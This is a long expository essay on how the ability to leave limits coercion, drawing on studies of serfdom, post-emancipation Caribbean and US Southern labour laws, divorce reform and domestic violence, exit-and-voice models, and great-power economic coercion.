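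Studying a single serf society avoids comparing whole regions, since the laws and the ruling class are much the same throughout. Klein and Ogilvie (2017), in *Was Domar Right?*, used data on 11,349 Bohemian serf villages in 1757. They found that lords coerced their serfs more where there was more land per worker, so Domar's effect outweighed the opposing one. This effect was much larger when they included the work of animals, and it weakened as land per worker rose.

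Klein and Ogilvie (2018) concluded that economic conditions shape serfdom even after accounting for politics. But it is hard to tell from a single year's data whether the economic conditions or the serfdom came first. If harsh lords drove people away, their villages would also have had more land per worker.

Plague offers a better test because it can kill many people on one manor and few on the next for reasons unrelated to the lord. Raster (2023), in *Contagious coercion*, collected thousands of contracts setting out how much work Estonian serfs owed, and compared manors that lost different numbers of people in the plagues of 1605–6, 1657 and 1710–12. In the last and worst of these, Estonia's population fell from about 400,000 to 170,000, and it took some sixty years to recover. Within small areas, a manor's death toll was unrelated to a long list of conditions there beforehand.

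Labor scarcity substantially increased the work that lords demanded. The effect was stronger where serfs had fewer alternatives and where landlords had more power as the main local employers, as Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model predicts. Estonian serfs had few places to go. Their lords were mostly Germans, who spoke a different language, heavily controlled access to the towns and helped one another recover runaways. Perhaps half of a town's residents were German, so a serf could not easily pass for a free man there.

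Each plague coincided with a war, and the last also with a Russian conquest that returned confiscated estates to the German nobility, so the effects of plague are hard to separate from those of war and conquest. Comparing manors within the country removes much of this problem, though armies may have damaged some places more than others. Even so, Raster provides the most direct evidence so far that scarcity can increase coercion.

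When the Estonian nobility abolished serfdom between 1816 and 1819, peasants gained the legal right to move within the country. But for decades landlords could still demand labour in place of rent, and they evicted many peasants. Few peasants had the money to buy land, and historians generally think living standards fell at first.

### Ruining the alternative

Planters in Britain's Caribbean colonies needed a new way to get cheap labour when slavery ended there on 1 August 1838. In many colonies, half or more of the former slaves had left the plantations by early autumn. Some bought small plots, and others squatted on abandoned estates or government land. Wages rose sharply, but by 1848 they had fallen back to their level before emancipation. *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages* (Dippel, Greif and Trefler, 2015) attributes the fall to "legal coercion", the planters' use of laws, courts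 and police to keep people from making a living elsewhere.

Governments kept public land off the market or sold it only in large lots. In Trinidad, the Crown owned 83% of the land and sold none of it for many years. Governments often collected more tax in total from small plots than from large estates. Magistrates, many of them former plantation overseers, imprisoned people for trespassing on abandoned estates, which they treated as theft. A worker who left mid-season or refused the long harvest hours could lose his cottage and see the planter destroy his crops. Planters also brought in indentured workers from India, and many colonies restricted emigration.

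Most of these measures hurt independent farmers, but they also lowered wages on the plantations. Suppose a worker adds 100 to a plantation's output and could make 40 on free land. If he and the planter split the difference, he gets 70. If the planters close the best free land and he could make only 20 on what remains, he gets 60, even though no one has used force against him.

In Dippel and colleagues' model of this idea, planters pay for coercion through a tax, and the government gives more weight to their profits when there are more of them. A fall in the price of sugar has two opposite effects on wages. It lowers wages by making each worker less valuable to a planter. It also drives some planters out of business, which reduces the planters' influence, so the government coerces workers less and wages rise.

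By 1913, the price of sugar had fallen to about a quarter of its 1838 level. Barbados was so well suited to sugar that its planters kept growing it on all the land they could. In the Virgin Islands, hurricanes wrecked the plantations, and few planters thought them worth rebuilding at such low prices. Former slaves there raised livestock on their own plots. Within twenty years, wages in the Virgin Islands relative to those in Barbados rose to about 2.7 times their earlier level, while imprisonment fell in the Virgin Islands and rose in Barbados. If only the demand for plantation labour had mattered, relative wages in the Virgin Islands should have fallen.

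Dippel and colleagues then compared all 14 sugar colonies from 1838 to 1913, using sugar's share of exports to measure the planters' power. They estimate that the lower price of sugar by itself reduced wages by about a fifth. Wages fell by this full amount in colonies that stayed in sugar. In colonies that left sugar altogether, the planters' loss of power more than offset the effect of the lower price, and wages ended about a fifth higher. The yearly imprisonment rate in those colonies fell by an amount equal to about half the average rate.

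Planters might have held on longer in colonies where they were already better at coercing people, which would distort the comparison. Dippel and colleagues therefore repeated it using only the part of sugar's decline that soil, climate and hurricanes could explain, and got very similar estimates. Imprisonment is a rough measure of coercion, since it includes ordinary crime and misses taxes and land sales. The effects of weaker coercion are also hard to separate from those of the land that planters gave up, which would have helped smallholders somewhat even if the law had stayed as harsh.

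### Punishing the rival

Southern planters in the United States faced a similar loss of labour after the Civil War, and complained that they were outbidding one another for workers. There were too many of them to collude informally, so most Southern states made it a crime to hire away someone else's worker before his contract ended, an offence known as *enticement*. England had made enticement an offence in 1351, soon after the Black Death.

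The fine works like any other cost to the rival. If the second lord expects to pay 20 a year for each family he takes in, on top of his usual 15, the first lord can take 35 + c. The families may never hear of the fine, since they notice only that nobody makes them an offer.

Naidu (2010), in *Recruitment Restrictions and Labor Markets*, gives examples of how the laws worked. In 1885, the Alabama Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a farmer who said he had not known that his new labourer was under contract. This made it risky to hire any stranger. In a 1923 Arkansas case, the court found a plantation company guilty even though it had paid a sharecropper's previous employers for the right to hire him. A South Carolina congressman told Congress in the early 1890s that an employer could use the law to hold a man he had not paid.

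The size of the fine mattered because planters could afford to pay it. A Black worker could not pay a fine of either $100 or $1,000, and local officials enforced the laws against workers as they pleased. Enticement cases set one white landowner against another, so courts were more likely to apply the law as written.

Naidu measured the effect on sharecroppers, who farmed someone else's land for part of the crop and usually signed one-year contracts, using the work histories of 172 Black farmers in one Arkansas county. Doubling the maximum fine from its average of $126 cut a sharecropper's chance of moving in a given year from 17% to about 12%. The paper's abstract gives a much larger effect, which the estimates in the paper do not support. Sharecroppers also became less likely to rise to a better kind of tenancy. This is weak evidence by itself, since it comes from one county and the maximum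 fine changed only twice.

Data on farm wages across the South support the same conclusion. When a state raised its fine by 10%, daily wages fell by between 0.1% and 0.2%. The effect is small, but these wages went to day labourers, whose contracts were seldom long enough for the law to cover. Their wages fell only because sharecropping, the next step up for them, had become less attractive. Naidu also found that pay rose less with age for Black farm workers who had spent their working lives under higher fines, perhaps because they had received fewer job offers.

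### When the barriers fail

Takers pay for barriers out of what they take, so a fall in their income can bring the barriers down just as they become more expensive to maintain. This happened in Jamaica, where sugar estates closed and the remaining planters had less money to guard more empty land. The number of small freehold farms rose from 2,114 in 1838 to 50,000 in 1860 and almost 112,000 in 1890. The new farmers also grew export crops and voted for politicians who served them, which made it harder to pass laws against them.

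Barriers also fail when people can leave for a place beyond the takers' reach. Arkansas could fine a planter for hiring his neighbour's sharecropper, but it could not fine a factory in Chicago for doing the same. Several Southern states passed laws to stop emigrant agents, the recruiters who found workers for employers in other states. Prentice studied two cases in which one state had such a law and its neighbour did not, and found no significant effect on migration. Large numbers of Black Southerners began to leave only in the 1910s, when Northern industry was booming. Before then, bans on recruiters may have had little effect because few people had reason to move to another state.

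Besides relying on the law, planters in the Mississippi Delta offered their Black workers credit, medical care and protection from violence by other white people. The protection was valuable because workers without civil rights could not count on the police or the courts. A family that left its planter lost that protection, so the danger of violence helped keep people in place even when their planter treated them reasonably well.

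In 1927, the Mississippi broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. *When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2013) describes how planters tried to keep their workers from leaving permanently. The Red Cross set up refugee camps that held 45% of the Black population from the flooded areas of Mississippi, Louisiana and Arkansas, but local white planters in effect ran many of them. Guards made Black refugees work on the levees and beat those they caught trying to leave. Planters could apply to the Red Cross to have their workers sent back, and one large cotton company moved its workers by special train to its own camp.

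Many left anyway. The flood had already taken their homes and that year's crop, so they had less to lose by going. The camps had also destroyed the planters' reputation as protectors. *The Chicago Defender*, a Black newspaper, reported the abuses and listed jobs in Northern cities. Once some families had settled in the North, others had someone to follow. Force in the camps may have kept some people in the Delta for a few more months, but it probably persuaded others to leave.

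Hornbeck and Naidu compared flooded counties with similar unflooded counties in the same states. The flooded counties lost Black population at once and did not regain it. Over the following decades, their landowners used more machinery and ran larger farms. Counties along other large Southern rivers, which had no such flood, showed little of this change, so being near a river probably does not explain it.

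Tractors were available to these planters before the flood, but few bought them while labour was cheap. The value of farmland did not rise as farming modernised, which suggests that the new methods were no more profitable for landowners than the old ones. The planters had good reason to try to stop their workers from leaving, but they could manage without them afterwards.

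## Those who stay: unequal exit and the power to complain

Many Black families left the Mississippi Delta after the flood of 1927, but many stayed. Some people's ability to leave may also help those who stay, or it may help only those who can leave. This depends first on whether the taker has to treat everyone alike.

Suppose ten families live in the first lord's valley. Each produces 100 a year and costs him 15. Eight of them could go only to the hills, where they would have 40, so their exit limit is 60. The other two are weavers who could have 45 elsewhere, so their limit is 55. If the lord has to ask everyone for the same amount, he can ask for 60, lose the weavers and earn 8 × 45 = 360, or ask for 55, keep everyone and earn 10 × 40 = 400. He does better with 55, and the other eight families then each keep 5 more than they would without the weavers.

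If he can ask different families for different amounts, he takes 55 from each weaver and 60 from everyone else, and earns 440, so the weavers' option to leave now helps only the weavers.

Even a lord who must treat everyone alike will not always try to keep the weavers. If they could have 60 elsewhere, he would have to lower his demand to 40 for everyone. That would bring him only 250, so he would rather let them go and take 60 from the rest.

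| Weavers' exit limit | Same demand for all | Weavers | Lord earns | Separate demands (weavers, others) | Lord earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 55 | stay | 400 | 55, 60 | 440 |
| 40 | 60 | leave | 360 | 40, 60 | 410 |
| 25 | 60 | leave | 360 | 25, 60 | 380 |

With two weavers, he keeps them only if their limit is at least 51. If five of the ten families were weavers with a limit of 40, he would earn 250 by keeping everyone and 225 by letting the weavers go, so all ten families would pay 40. Equal treatment therefore helps people who are stuck mainly when many of their neighbours could leave, or when those neighbours could do only slightly better elsewhere. Otherwise, a rule against favouring the weavers drives them away, and the other eight families pay 60 with or without the rule.

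A lord who has to raise a fixed sum may charge some families more when others pay less or leave. Suppose he owes his king 400 a year and collects 40 from each of ten families, until the two families of weavers get a chance to leave and will pay no more than 20 each. The other eight families then have to pay 45 each if he accepts that rate, or 50 each if he refuses and the weavers go.

### Losing the people who complain

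The families who stay may also lose the neighbours who were best at standing up to the lord. Hirschman worried about this in American schools. When a public school gets worse, the parents who care most about education are often the first to move their children to a private one. These parents would also have fought hardest to improve the public school, which loses little money when they leave. He saw the same danger when desegregation let educated Black families leave inner-city neighbourhoods.

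A government can deliberately use departures this way. *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (Gehlbach 2006) describes how East Germany encouraged some of its most outspoken critics to emigrate to the West while keeping the penalties for dissent high.

Hirschman also argued the opposite, that complaints work best when the people making them could credibly leave. A railway has more reason to listen to a passenger who owns a car than to one who has no other way to travel.

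### A game of leaving and complaining

In *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, Clark, Golder and Golder (2017) turned this second argument into a game. A government has taken something worth 1 from a citizen. She can leave, complain, or stay and say nothing. If she complains, the government either gives back what it took or ignores her. If it ignores her, she decides again whether to leave.

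Staying silent is worth 0 to her, leaving is worth E, and complaining reduces her payoff by c. The government values her continued presence and support at L. Both c and L are greater than zero.

| What happens | Citizen gets | Government gets |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves at once | E | 1 |
| She stays silent | 0 | 1 + L |
| She complains and it gives way | 1 − c | L |
| She complains, it ignores her, she leaves | E − c | 1 |
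| She complains, it ignores her, she stays | −c | 1 + L |

The solution starts with the last move. A citizen whose complaint has failed leaves only if E is greater than zero. If the government knows she would stay, it can ignore her and get 1 + L, more than the L it would get by giving way. If it knows she would leave, it gets 1 by ignoring her, so it gives way if L is greater than 1. A complaint therefore succeeds only if the citizen would otherwise leave and the government values her staying more than what it took from her.

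Suppose the lord seizes a family's orchard, worth 10 a year. He gets another 25 a year from the family as long as it stays. The family would be 4 better off leaving than staying without the orchard, and it would lose 2 by complaining. If he ignores the complaint, the family leaves, and he keeps the orchard but loses the 25. He therefore gives the orchard back. The family regains the 10 and loses 2 by complaining, so it gains 8, more than the 4 it would gain by leaving.

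If complaining cost 7, the family would get only 3 by complaining and would leave without doing so, although the lord would have given in. If he got only 8 a year from the family, he would keep the orchard and let the family go. If the family would be worse off elsewhere, he could keep both the orchard and the family.

Clark and colleagues then let the government decide whether to take anything. It takes from everyone except the citizens who could leave and whose support it needs. Nobody complains in this version, because those citizens have nothing to complain about and the others know that complaining would not help. Silence is therefore poor evidence that people are content. Someone who wrongly believes that the government needs her may still complain and be ignored.

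The result is less surprising than it sounds, because Clark and colleagues define exit broadly enough to include voting against the government and working less, as well as emigrating. By that definition, workers who strike are using exit even if no other employer is within reach. The claim that complaints have no power without exit is then close to the claim that people need something they can withhold, which is plausible but doesn't show that they need somewhere else to go.

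### Why a better exit can make people quieter

Clark and colleagues leave out the difficulty of getting people to act together. In Gehlbach's model, people first decide whether to take on the burden of organising. If they do, they bargain with their leader and the two sides split equally the total gain from their staying. If they don't, the leader offers them exactly what they could get elsewhere.

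Suppose they have 100 to divide, leaving is worth v to the people, and the leader would have u if they left. Organised people get (100 + v − u)/2 and unorganised people get v. Organising is worthwhile if it costs less than the difference,

(100 − v − u)/2

which shrinks as v rises. The table shows what happens if organising costs 25 and the leader would have nothing without his people.

| Leaving is worth | Unorganised people get | Organised people get | Do they organise? | People end up with | Leader gets |
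|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 90 | no | 80 | 20 |
| 60 | 60 | 80 | no | 60 | 40 |
| 40 | 40 | 70 | yes | 45 | 30 |
| 20 | 20 | 60 | yes | 35 | 40 |
| 0 | 0 | 50 | yes | 25 | 50 |

So Hirschman was right that a better exit can discourage protest, but people may still be better off. If the value of leaving rises from 40 to 60, they stop organising and end up with 60 instead of 45. This doesn't depend on the equal split. Under the outside option principle, organising would gain them 10 when leaving is worth 40 and nothing when it is worth 60.

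A leader can lose income by making it harder for people to leave. If he reduces the value of leaving from 60 to 40, his people organise and his income falls from 40 to 30. A smaller cut, to 55, would have left them unorganised and raised his income to 45. Once they organise, he gets more than his original 40 only if leaving is worth less than 20. Gehlbach concludes that leaders always want to make organising harder but may or may not want to restrict exit.

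People also have less reason to organise when their leaving would do the leader little harm. In Russia in the 1990s, workers often quietly put up with long delays in their wages. Gehlbach notes that the delays were concentrated among employers who dominated the local labour market and had little fear of losing staff.

In the model, loyalty can leave people worse or better off. If it makes them reluctant to leave, it lowers the value of leaving and they end up with less, even when it leads them to organise. If it makes them more willing to fight for change, it lowers the cost of organising. When the value of leaving is 40, cutting that cost from 25 to 10 raises what they end up with from 45 to 60.

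In 1989, East Germans began to leave and to protest at almost the same time. Hungary opened its border with Austria in May, and tens of thousands left that way. Large crowds protested in Leipzig and East Berlin, and in November the government opened the Berlin Wall. Clark and colleagues see this as evidence that a new way out gave people the power to protest, and that the government had needed them all along. But in Gehlbach's model, a better exit alone would have made them less likely to organise. He points out that protest had also become safer, since the Soviet Union had not intervened in Poland or Hungary, and that new East German leaders were more worried about losing people. He also cites a local comparison by Pfaff and Kim, who found more protest where more people had left, but less where a great many had.

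### The danger of a partial exit

Schoppa argues in *Taking Voice Seriously* that both models neglect the power of people who cannot leave. If a dictator raises the price of water fivefold, nobody can escape the increase on their own, so people have a strong reason to act together. People who have lived in one place for years are also more likely to know and trust one another. Even a selfish ruler may want to hear from them, since he gains nothing from a tax that makes farmers eat their seed corn. Schoppa cites work by Ahmed and Stasavage showing that early rulers were more likely to set up councils where they could not easily judge how much tax farmers could bear.

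Schoppa therefore expects governments to respond best when leaving is very easy or impossible, and worst when it is possible but difficult, because people may then neither leave nor organise. The political theorist Robert Taylor, in *Exit Left*, also thinks the most vulnerable people fare worst in this middle range, because the better-off leave and everyone else remains with a weaker voice.

Taylor and Schoppa disagree about the remedy. Taylor would make leaving affordable for poor people too. When a child left a failing school, for example, public money would follow the child, with more for poor families. He thinks a system without exit is unrealistic in the United States, where parents have a constitutional right to choose private schools and can also move to a richer district. Schoppa replies that most families have only a few schools or hospitals within reach, so such schemes would leave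 them with only a partial exit.

Schoppa derived his curves from reasoning rather than measurement, and he calls for experiments to test them. His argument about people who cannot leave seems stronger under elected governments than under lords. Estonian serfs had few places to go, and their lords still demanded more work when labour became scarce.

### Divorce and domestic violence

Researchers can use divorce law to test whether easier exit helps people who stay. Where a divorce requires the other spouse's consent or proof of fault, a violent husband can make it hard for his wife to leave. *Unilateral divorce* allows either spouse to end the marriage alone. If the threat to leave restrains abuse, introducing unilateral divorce should reduce violence even in marriages that continue.

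American states adopted unilateral divorce in different years, mostly in the 1970s, and *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (Stevenson and Wolfers, 2006) compares them. In states that adopted it, suicide among women fell by 8% to 16%, domestic violence against men and women fell by roughly 30%, and murders of women by their partners fell by 10%. Another version of the paper found no significant change in men's suicides and described the evidence on murder as only suggestive.

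In 2005, Spain introduced unilateral divorce and dropped a compulsory year of separation. *Domestic Violence and Divorce Law* (Brassiolo 2014) compared married couples with unmarried ones, for whom leaving had not become any easier. Violence fell among the married couples relative to the unmarried, according to the research review in *Don't Leave Me Alone* (Calabresi 2024). Calabresi also reports a study of Egypt, where easier divorce reduced abuse of wives whose children were still young enough for the mother to keep custody if she left.

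These results suggest that exit can protect people, but part of the fall in violence may have come from the most violent marriages ending. That would lower the average level of violence in the remaining marriages even if no husband changed his behaviour.

In Mexico, men's violence against their partners eventually rose after states introduced unilateral divorce, which they did one after another from 2008. *The Impact of No-Fault Unilateral Divorce Laws on Divorce Rates in Mexico* (Hoehn-Velasco and Penglase, 2021) found that divorce rates increased dramatically in the three years after a state's reform, so the law did make it easier to leave. *Divorce laws and intimate partner violence* (Garcia-Ramos, 2021) used the different dates of the reforms to estimate their effect on violence. It found no change in the short term, but a rise of 3.7 percentage points in the long term. The rise appeared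 five to nine years after the reform, among women who stayed married. Divorces among violent couples cannot easily explain this rise, since they should have made the remaining marriages less violent on average.

Calabresi repeated the analysis with surveys up to 2021 and a method that allows the effect to differ between states. Physical violence again rose after five to nine years, but by much less. The increase was about 0.7 percentage points, or 7.2% of the 2006 level, when 9.7% of women reported such violence. Calabresi found no clear effect on other kinds of violence, or on physical violence before or after that period. *Do Spouses Negotiate in the Shadow of the Law?* reports no effect of the Mexican reforms on suicide or homicide.

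The dates of the reforms are also uncertain. Mexico's Supreme Court ruled in favour of unilateral divorce in 2015, so some wives could probably leave before their state changed its code. The size of the increase is therefore in doubt, but the Mexican evidence does not show the protection found in the United States and Spain.

### When a threat to leave provokes the taker

A wife may want to leave because her husband is violent, but he may also use violence to stop her from leaving. Easier divorce gives him a reason to hold back if violence would drive her away, and a reason to be more violent if he thinks he can frighten her into staying.

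Before the reform, the law kept her in the marriage without his having to give up anything. Suppose that she would now stay willingly only if he gave up 30 of what he takes from her. If he would lose 50 by intimidating her, because the police would arrest him and his neighbours would shun him, he does better to give up the 30, but if he would lose only 10, he does better to intimidate her. Garcia-Ramos gives a similar explanation in a press release carried by the science news service idw: women in Mexico who report violence to the police often meet with little understanding, so men can use violence to put pressure on them, whereas in other countries the men would have to fear prosecution.

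A husband may also turn violent because he resents his wife's independence, even if violence does nothing to stop her leaving. Calabresi found signs of both motives. Violence rose among married women who lived in cities, had no indigenous background, or had finished primary or secondary school, all of whom could probably have managed alone more easily. The reform's effects on employment and say in household decisions were also clearest among these women, so they may have gained bargaining power and suffered more violence.

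The threat to leave also fails if the taker thinks it is too late to prevent the departure. A husband who is sure his wife will leave whatever he does has no more reason to restrain himself than a roving bandit has.

Predation also depends on what the taker expects to lose, as another Spanish reform shows. *Bargaining under Threats (2021)* studies changes that replaced the mother's sole decision over custody with a joint one, unless there was evidence of violence. This shifted bargaining power from mothers to fathers and did not give mothers a better exit, yet violence between partners fell substantially. Fathers who were less afraid of losing their children may have had less reason to use threats to prevent a divorce. A violent father could also lose his claim to joint custody.

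### Is the right to leave enough?

Taylor defends exit for more than its effect on actual violence. He belongs to the republican tradition in philosophy, which holds that people are unfree if someone else has arbitrary power over them, and which calls such power *domination*. A wife whose husband could beat her with impunity is dominated even if he never does. If she can leave safely and support herself, she no longer depends on his good will.

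He accepts that a legal right to divorce may not achieve this, because threats or poverty can keep a woman at home. He would have the state enforce restraining orders, pay for shelters and help women train for jobs. He is much more sceptical of strengthening people's voice directly, through measures such as workplace rules or compulsory works councils, because the officials who enforce them need discretion that they could abuse. He finds it hard to imagine how a state could strengthen voice inside a marriage without regulating who does the housework. He admits that his own proposals need officials too, but a voucher gives an official less power over a household than an inspection would.

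The philosopher Susan Moller Okin doubted that money and legal protection would be enough. In "Mistresses of Their Own Destiny" (2002), she criticised liberals who would let religious and cultural groups govern their members as long as anyone could leave. In some groups, girls get less schooling than boys, marry young, and grow up believing that their duty is to their husband and family. Leaving may then be unthinkable to them, or may mean losing everyone they know, so the women with the most reason to leave are often the least able to. Okin also pointed out that a woman may want to keep her religion and be treated fairly within it, which a right to leave doesn't give her.

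Taylor's measures make leaving easier, but Okin's objection is about how people come to see the alternative to staying. German workers who underestimated their pay elsewhere could be told the correct figure, but information alone will not undo the effects of an upbringing. Her argument is a reason to educate girls before they marry. The Mexican results give this some support, since violence did not rise among women with higher education, though it did rise among less educated women who had finished primary school.

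The anarchist writer Kevin Carson, in *Exit and Voice*, objects to relying on exit even when people can leave. He has in mind proposals such as Curtis Yarvin's "Patchwork", a world of many thousands of tiny countries owned by corporations. Residents could move, but would have no say in how the owners ran them. Carson argues that every workplace, housing block or power network needs some common rules. If the people there have no voice, the owner sets the rules and everyone else has to submit or leave. Carson doesn't object to exit itself, and would let people act without permission wherever possible and decide democratically wherever they need a single policy.

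A defender of exit could point to the two valleys, where competition raised what each family kept from 40 to 85 without giving anyone a vote. But this required free movement and a rival lord who did not collude. If moving costs a family 20, its lord can do it any harm worth less than 20 without giving it reason to leave. Carson's objection is strongest in that case, because a vote might restrain the lord when the threat to leave cannot. The objection would partly remain even if owners behaved well, because he thinks freedom includes a say in the decisions that affect people where they live now, which a choice of landlords does not provide.

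### When leaving ends cooperation

Carson's cooperatives would depend on members who stay and do their share. In 1958, China forced its farmers into communes they could not leave, and a terrible famine followed. The economist Justin Yifu Lin argued in 1990 that losing the right to leave had contributed to the famine, because farmers who worked hard could no longer walk away from those who didn't, so lazy members had less to fear. Other economists dispute how much this mattered.

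*Exit rights open complex pathways to cooperation* (Shen, Jusup and colleagues, 2020) presents an evolutionary model based on Lin's idea. Each person cooperates, exploits others or leaves. Unlike a lord, an exploiter is no stronger than anyone else. When two cooperators meet, they earn 1 each. When an exploiter meets a cooperator, the exploiter earns b, between 1 and 2, and the cooperator earns nothing. Two exploiters also earn nothing. Someone who leaves earns a fixed amount, e, which is less than 1. Behaviour that earns more becomes more common.

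If people meet at random and only once, everyone ends up leaving, however little they earn by it. Suppose exploiting a cooperator earns b = 1.5 and leaving earns e = 0.1. Exploiters always earn more than cooperators, so cooperators become rarer. Once cooperators are less than about 7% of the population, exploiters earn less than 0.1, and leaving earns more than exploiting or cooperating. The exploiters disappear, but everyone now earns 0.1 instead of the 1 they could have earned by all cooperating.

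If the same people meet many times, or know one another's reputations, cooperators can protect themselves by refusing to help exploiters. Exploiters left with one another earn nothing, so even a tiny payoff from leaving is enough to break up a population of them. Cooperation can then take over, because it has a higher payoff than leaving.

Shen and colleagues also simulated people on a grid who meet only their four neighbours and tend to copy those who earn more. When b is 1.4, the outcome depends on the payoff for leaving.

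| Leaving pays | Who survives |
|---|---|
| 0 or less | only exploiters |
| between 0 and about 0.49 | cooperators, exploiters and leavers |
| about 0.49 to 0.52 | only cooperators |
| more than about 0.52 | only leavers |

When the payoff from leaving is below 0.49, the three groups rise and fall in turn. Exploiters spread among cooperators until they have few left to exploit, people who leave then do better than exploiters, and cooperators recover once exploiters are rare. Just above 0.49, so many people leave that the exploiters die out, while a few clusters of cooperators survive and later fill the grid. If the payoff from leaving is slightly higher still, the cooperators die out before the exploiters do. Everyone then gets little more than half the payoff that each meeting between cooperators would have given them.

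## Small states between great powers

A country can't move away from a domineering neighbour, but it can turn to another supplier, market or protector. Hirschman studied this kind of exit in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), long before he wrote about customers and schools. He argued that a large country can use ordinary trade to get its way with a smaller one to the extent that ending the trade would hurt the smaller one more.

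Hirschman had Nazi Germany in mind. By 1938, Germany was buying more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria supplied only 1 or 2 percent of Germany's imports.

Suppose a small country gains 20 a year by selling grain to a large neighbour. It would gain only 5 by selling to other buyers, so losing the neighbour's business would cost it 15. The neighbour could buy its grain elsewhere for an extra 1, so it can demand concessions worth up to 15 while risking very little.

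The neighbour can also raise this limit. If it pays 2 a year above the usual price, the small country's gain rises to 22. If farmers respond by planting a crop that hardly anyone else buys, the gain they could get elsewhere falls from 5 to 1. The limit is then 22 − 1 = 21, so by spending 2 the neighbour can demand 6 more. Hirschman called the power that comes from this dependence the "influence effect". Eichengreen (2026) describes how economists ignored the book for decades and became interested in it again when governments returned to using trade as a weapon.

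Hirschman thought a small country's simplest defence was to spread its trade among many partners. He devised an index of how concentrated a country's trade is, and competition authorities now use a version of it to measure how far a few firms dominate a market.

### What a dominant country can demand

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, turn these ideas into a model with three stages. First, every government sets policies for its own industries, such as a subsidy for a domestic payment system. Next, one dominant country, the "hegemon", makes demands of foreign firms. It may want money, a change in what they buy, or a political concession. A firm that refuses loses access to everything the hegemon controls. Finally, the firms produce and trade. A firm accepts the demand if

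V − T ≥ Vᵒ

where V is what it earns with access, T is the cost of meeting the demand, and Vᵒ is what it would earn after refusing. This is the exit limit in another form: if a firm earns 100 with access and 40 without it, the hegemon can demand up to 60.

The hegemon does best to threaten to withhold all its goods at once. Suppose a firm earns 100 using the hegemon's machine parts and payment system. It would earn 85 without the parts, because it could buy substitutes abroad, and 80 without the payment system. Without either, it would earn only 40, because it could no longer pay for the foreign substitutes. The hegemon could therefore demand up to 15 by threatening to withhold only the parts, 20 by threatening to withhold only the payment system, and 60 by threatening to withhold both. Combining threats adds less when two goods are useful only together, since losing one already causes most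 of the loss.

The hegemon can also enlist other countries' firms. SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments, is a Belgian cooperative, but Clayton and colleagues expect that the United States can get it to join in US threats.

Threats against one firm at a time are easy to believe because the hegemon loses almost nothing by cutting off a single bank, though it might lose a great deal by cutting off a whole country. A bank that gives in also ignores how its choice affects everyone else. For example, the hegemon might tell each bank in a country to stop using the domestic payment system. If obeying costs a bank 1 and refusing costs it 10, every bank obeys. The domestic system then loses its users, and the whole country is less able to refuse the next demand.

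*The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) compares coercing firms with coercing governments. A hegemon that presses firms exploits the gap between what a concession costs the firm and what it is worth to the hegemon. It gives up some of that advantage if it presses a government instead, but it may reach firms over which it has little power of its own.

The hegemon also tries to increase how much better off other countries are accepting its terms than refusing them. It can make its own goods more attractive or foreign alternatives worse, and cheap exports do both. In the model, a country such as China may prefer to subsidise its manufacturers, because low prices discourage other countries from building factories that could replace China's. Textbook trade theory suggests instead that a large country should restrict its exports to raise their price.

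### Why a small supplier can matter

Hirschman's advice to spread trade leaves open how much a country has to move to other suppliers. Clayton and colleagues find that a small amount can be enough if one supplier controls nearly everything. When a hegemon with a share ω of a country's foreign supplies withdraws, the cost of getting the same supplies from the remaining foreign sellers is multiplied by

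(1/(1 − ω))^(1/(σ − 1))

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily buyers can replace one supplier's product with another's. Their main estimates use 1.78 for financial services, which are hard to replace, and 6 for goods and other services. The formula gives these results:

| Hegemon's share of foreign supply | Cost of financial services is multiplied by | Cost of goods and other services is multiplied by |
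|---|---|---|
| 45% | 2.2 | 1.13 |
| 55% | 2.8 | 1.17 |
| 85% | 11 | 1.46 |
| 95% | 47 | 1.82 |

Lowering the hegemon's share from 55% to 45% makes little difference, but lowering it from 95% to 85% cuts the damage in finance by three-quarters, because the supply that the hegemon cannot withdraw triples, from 5% to 15%. The country also becomes only slightly more dependent on other suppliers. If one other supplier's share rises from 5% to 15%, that supplier's withdrawal would multiply the cost of financial services by only 1.23, compared with 1.07 before.

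The table exaggerates the total damage because firms can also turn to suppliers at home. The full measure of power accounts for this option by estimating the profit a country's firms would lose if the hegemon cut them off. From 2019 data, Clayton and colleagues estimate that almost all of China's power comes from manufacturing, while finance is an important source of American power. The United States and the countries aligned with it often control more than 80% or 90% of the financial services that other countries import.

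On these estimates, a Chinese system that provided 10% of the world's financial services could weaken American threats considerably, even though it would be tiny beside the American one, because a bank that had lost access to dollars would have somewhere to go. The small size of the alternatives to the dollar may therefore be less reassuring than many people in Washington think.

This result requires the small supplier to have room for new customers. The estimates treat each target as too small to affect world prices, but if the hegemon cut off twenty countries at once, they would all turn to the same 15% of the market. The supplier must also be willing to serve a country that the hegemon is punishing, and it may fear being punished too.

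### When every country insures itself

Firms in the model keep only what they could have earned by refusing, so a government gains by improving that alternative, even if its firms never use it. But some alternatives are good only if enough people use them. A payment system with few members is of little use, and a factory that makes only a few hundred engines a year makes each one at a high cost.

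Suppose a country earns 100 through the hegemon's payment system, which many countries share. Its domestic system would bring in 60 if all its banks used it, but only 40 if most had joined the foreign one. If most banks join, the hegemon can demand 60 and leave the country with 40. If the government bans the foreign system, the country keeps 60. The ban gives up the extra 40 that the shared system could have produced, but the hegemon would have taken 60.

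In the basic version of the model, every government reasons this way, so all of them withdraw and the hegemon has nobody left to coerce. They would all have done better if there had been no coercion to protect themselves from. Clayton and colleagues call complete withdrawal an extreme case, but their more general model has the same tendency, and each government ignores the harm its withdrawal does to the others.

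The hegemon can do better by limiting its own demands. If a country would earn 100 by joining and 60 alone, a hegemon that commits in advance to taking no more than 30% leaves the country with at least 70. The country is then better off joining, and the hegemon can collect 30 instead of nothing. This may explain why powerful countries support international organisations whose rules restrain them.

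Such a bargain can collapse as countries leave. Suppose enough of them withdraw that the shared system brings a member only 80. The hegemon takes 30%, or 24, which leaves the member 56, less than its domestic system would bring. So it withdraws too, which makes the system worth even less to the remaining members. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop".

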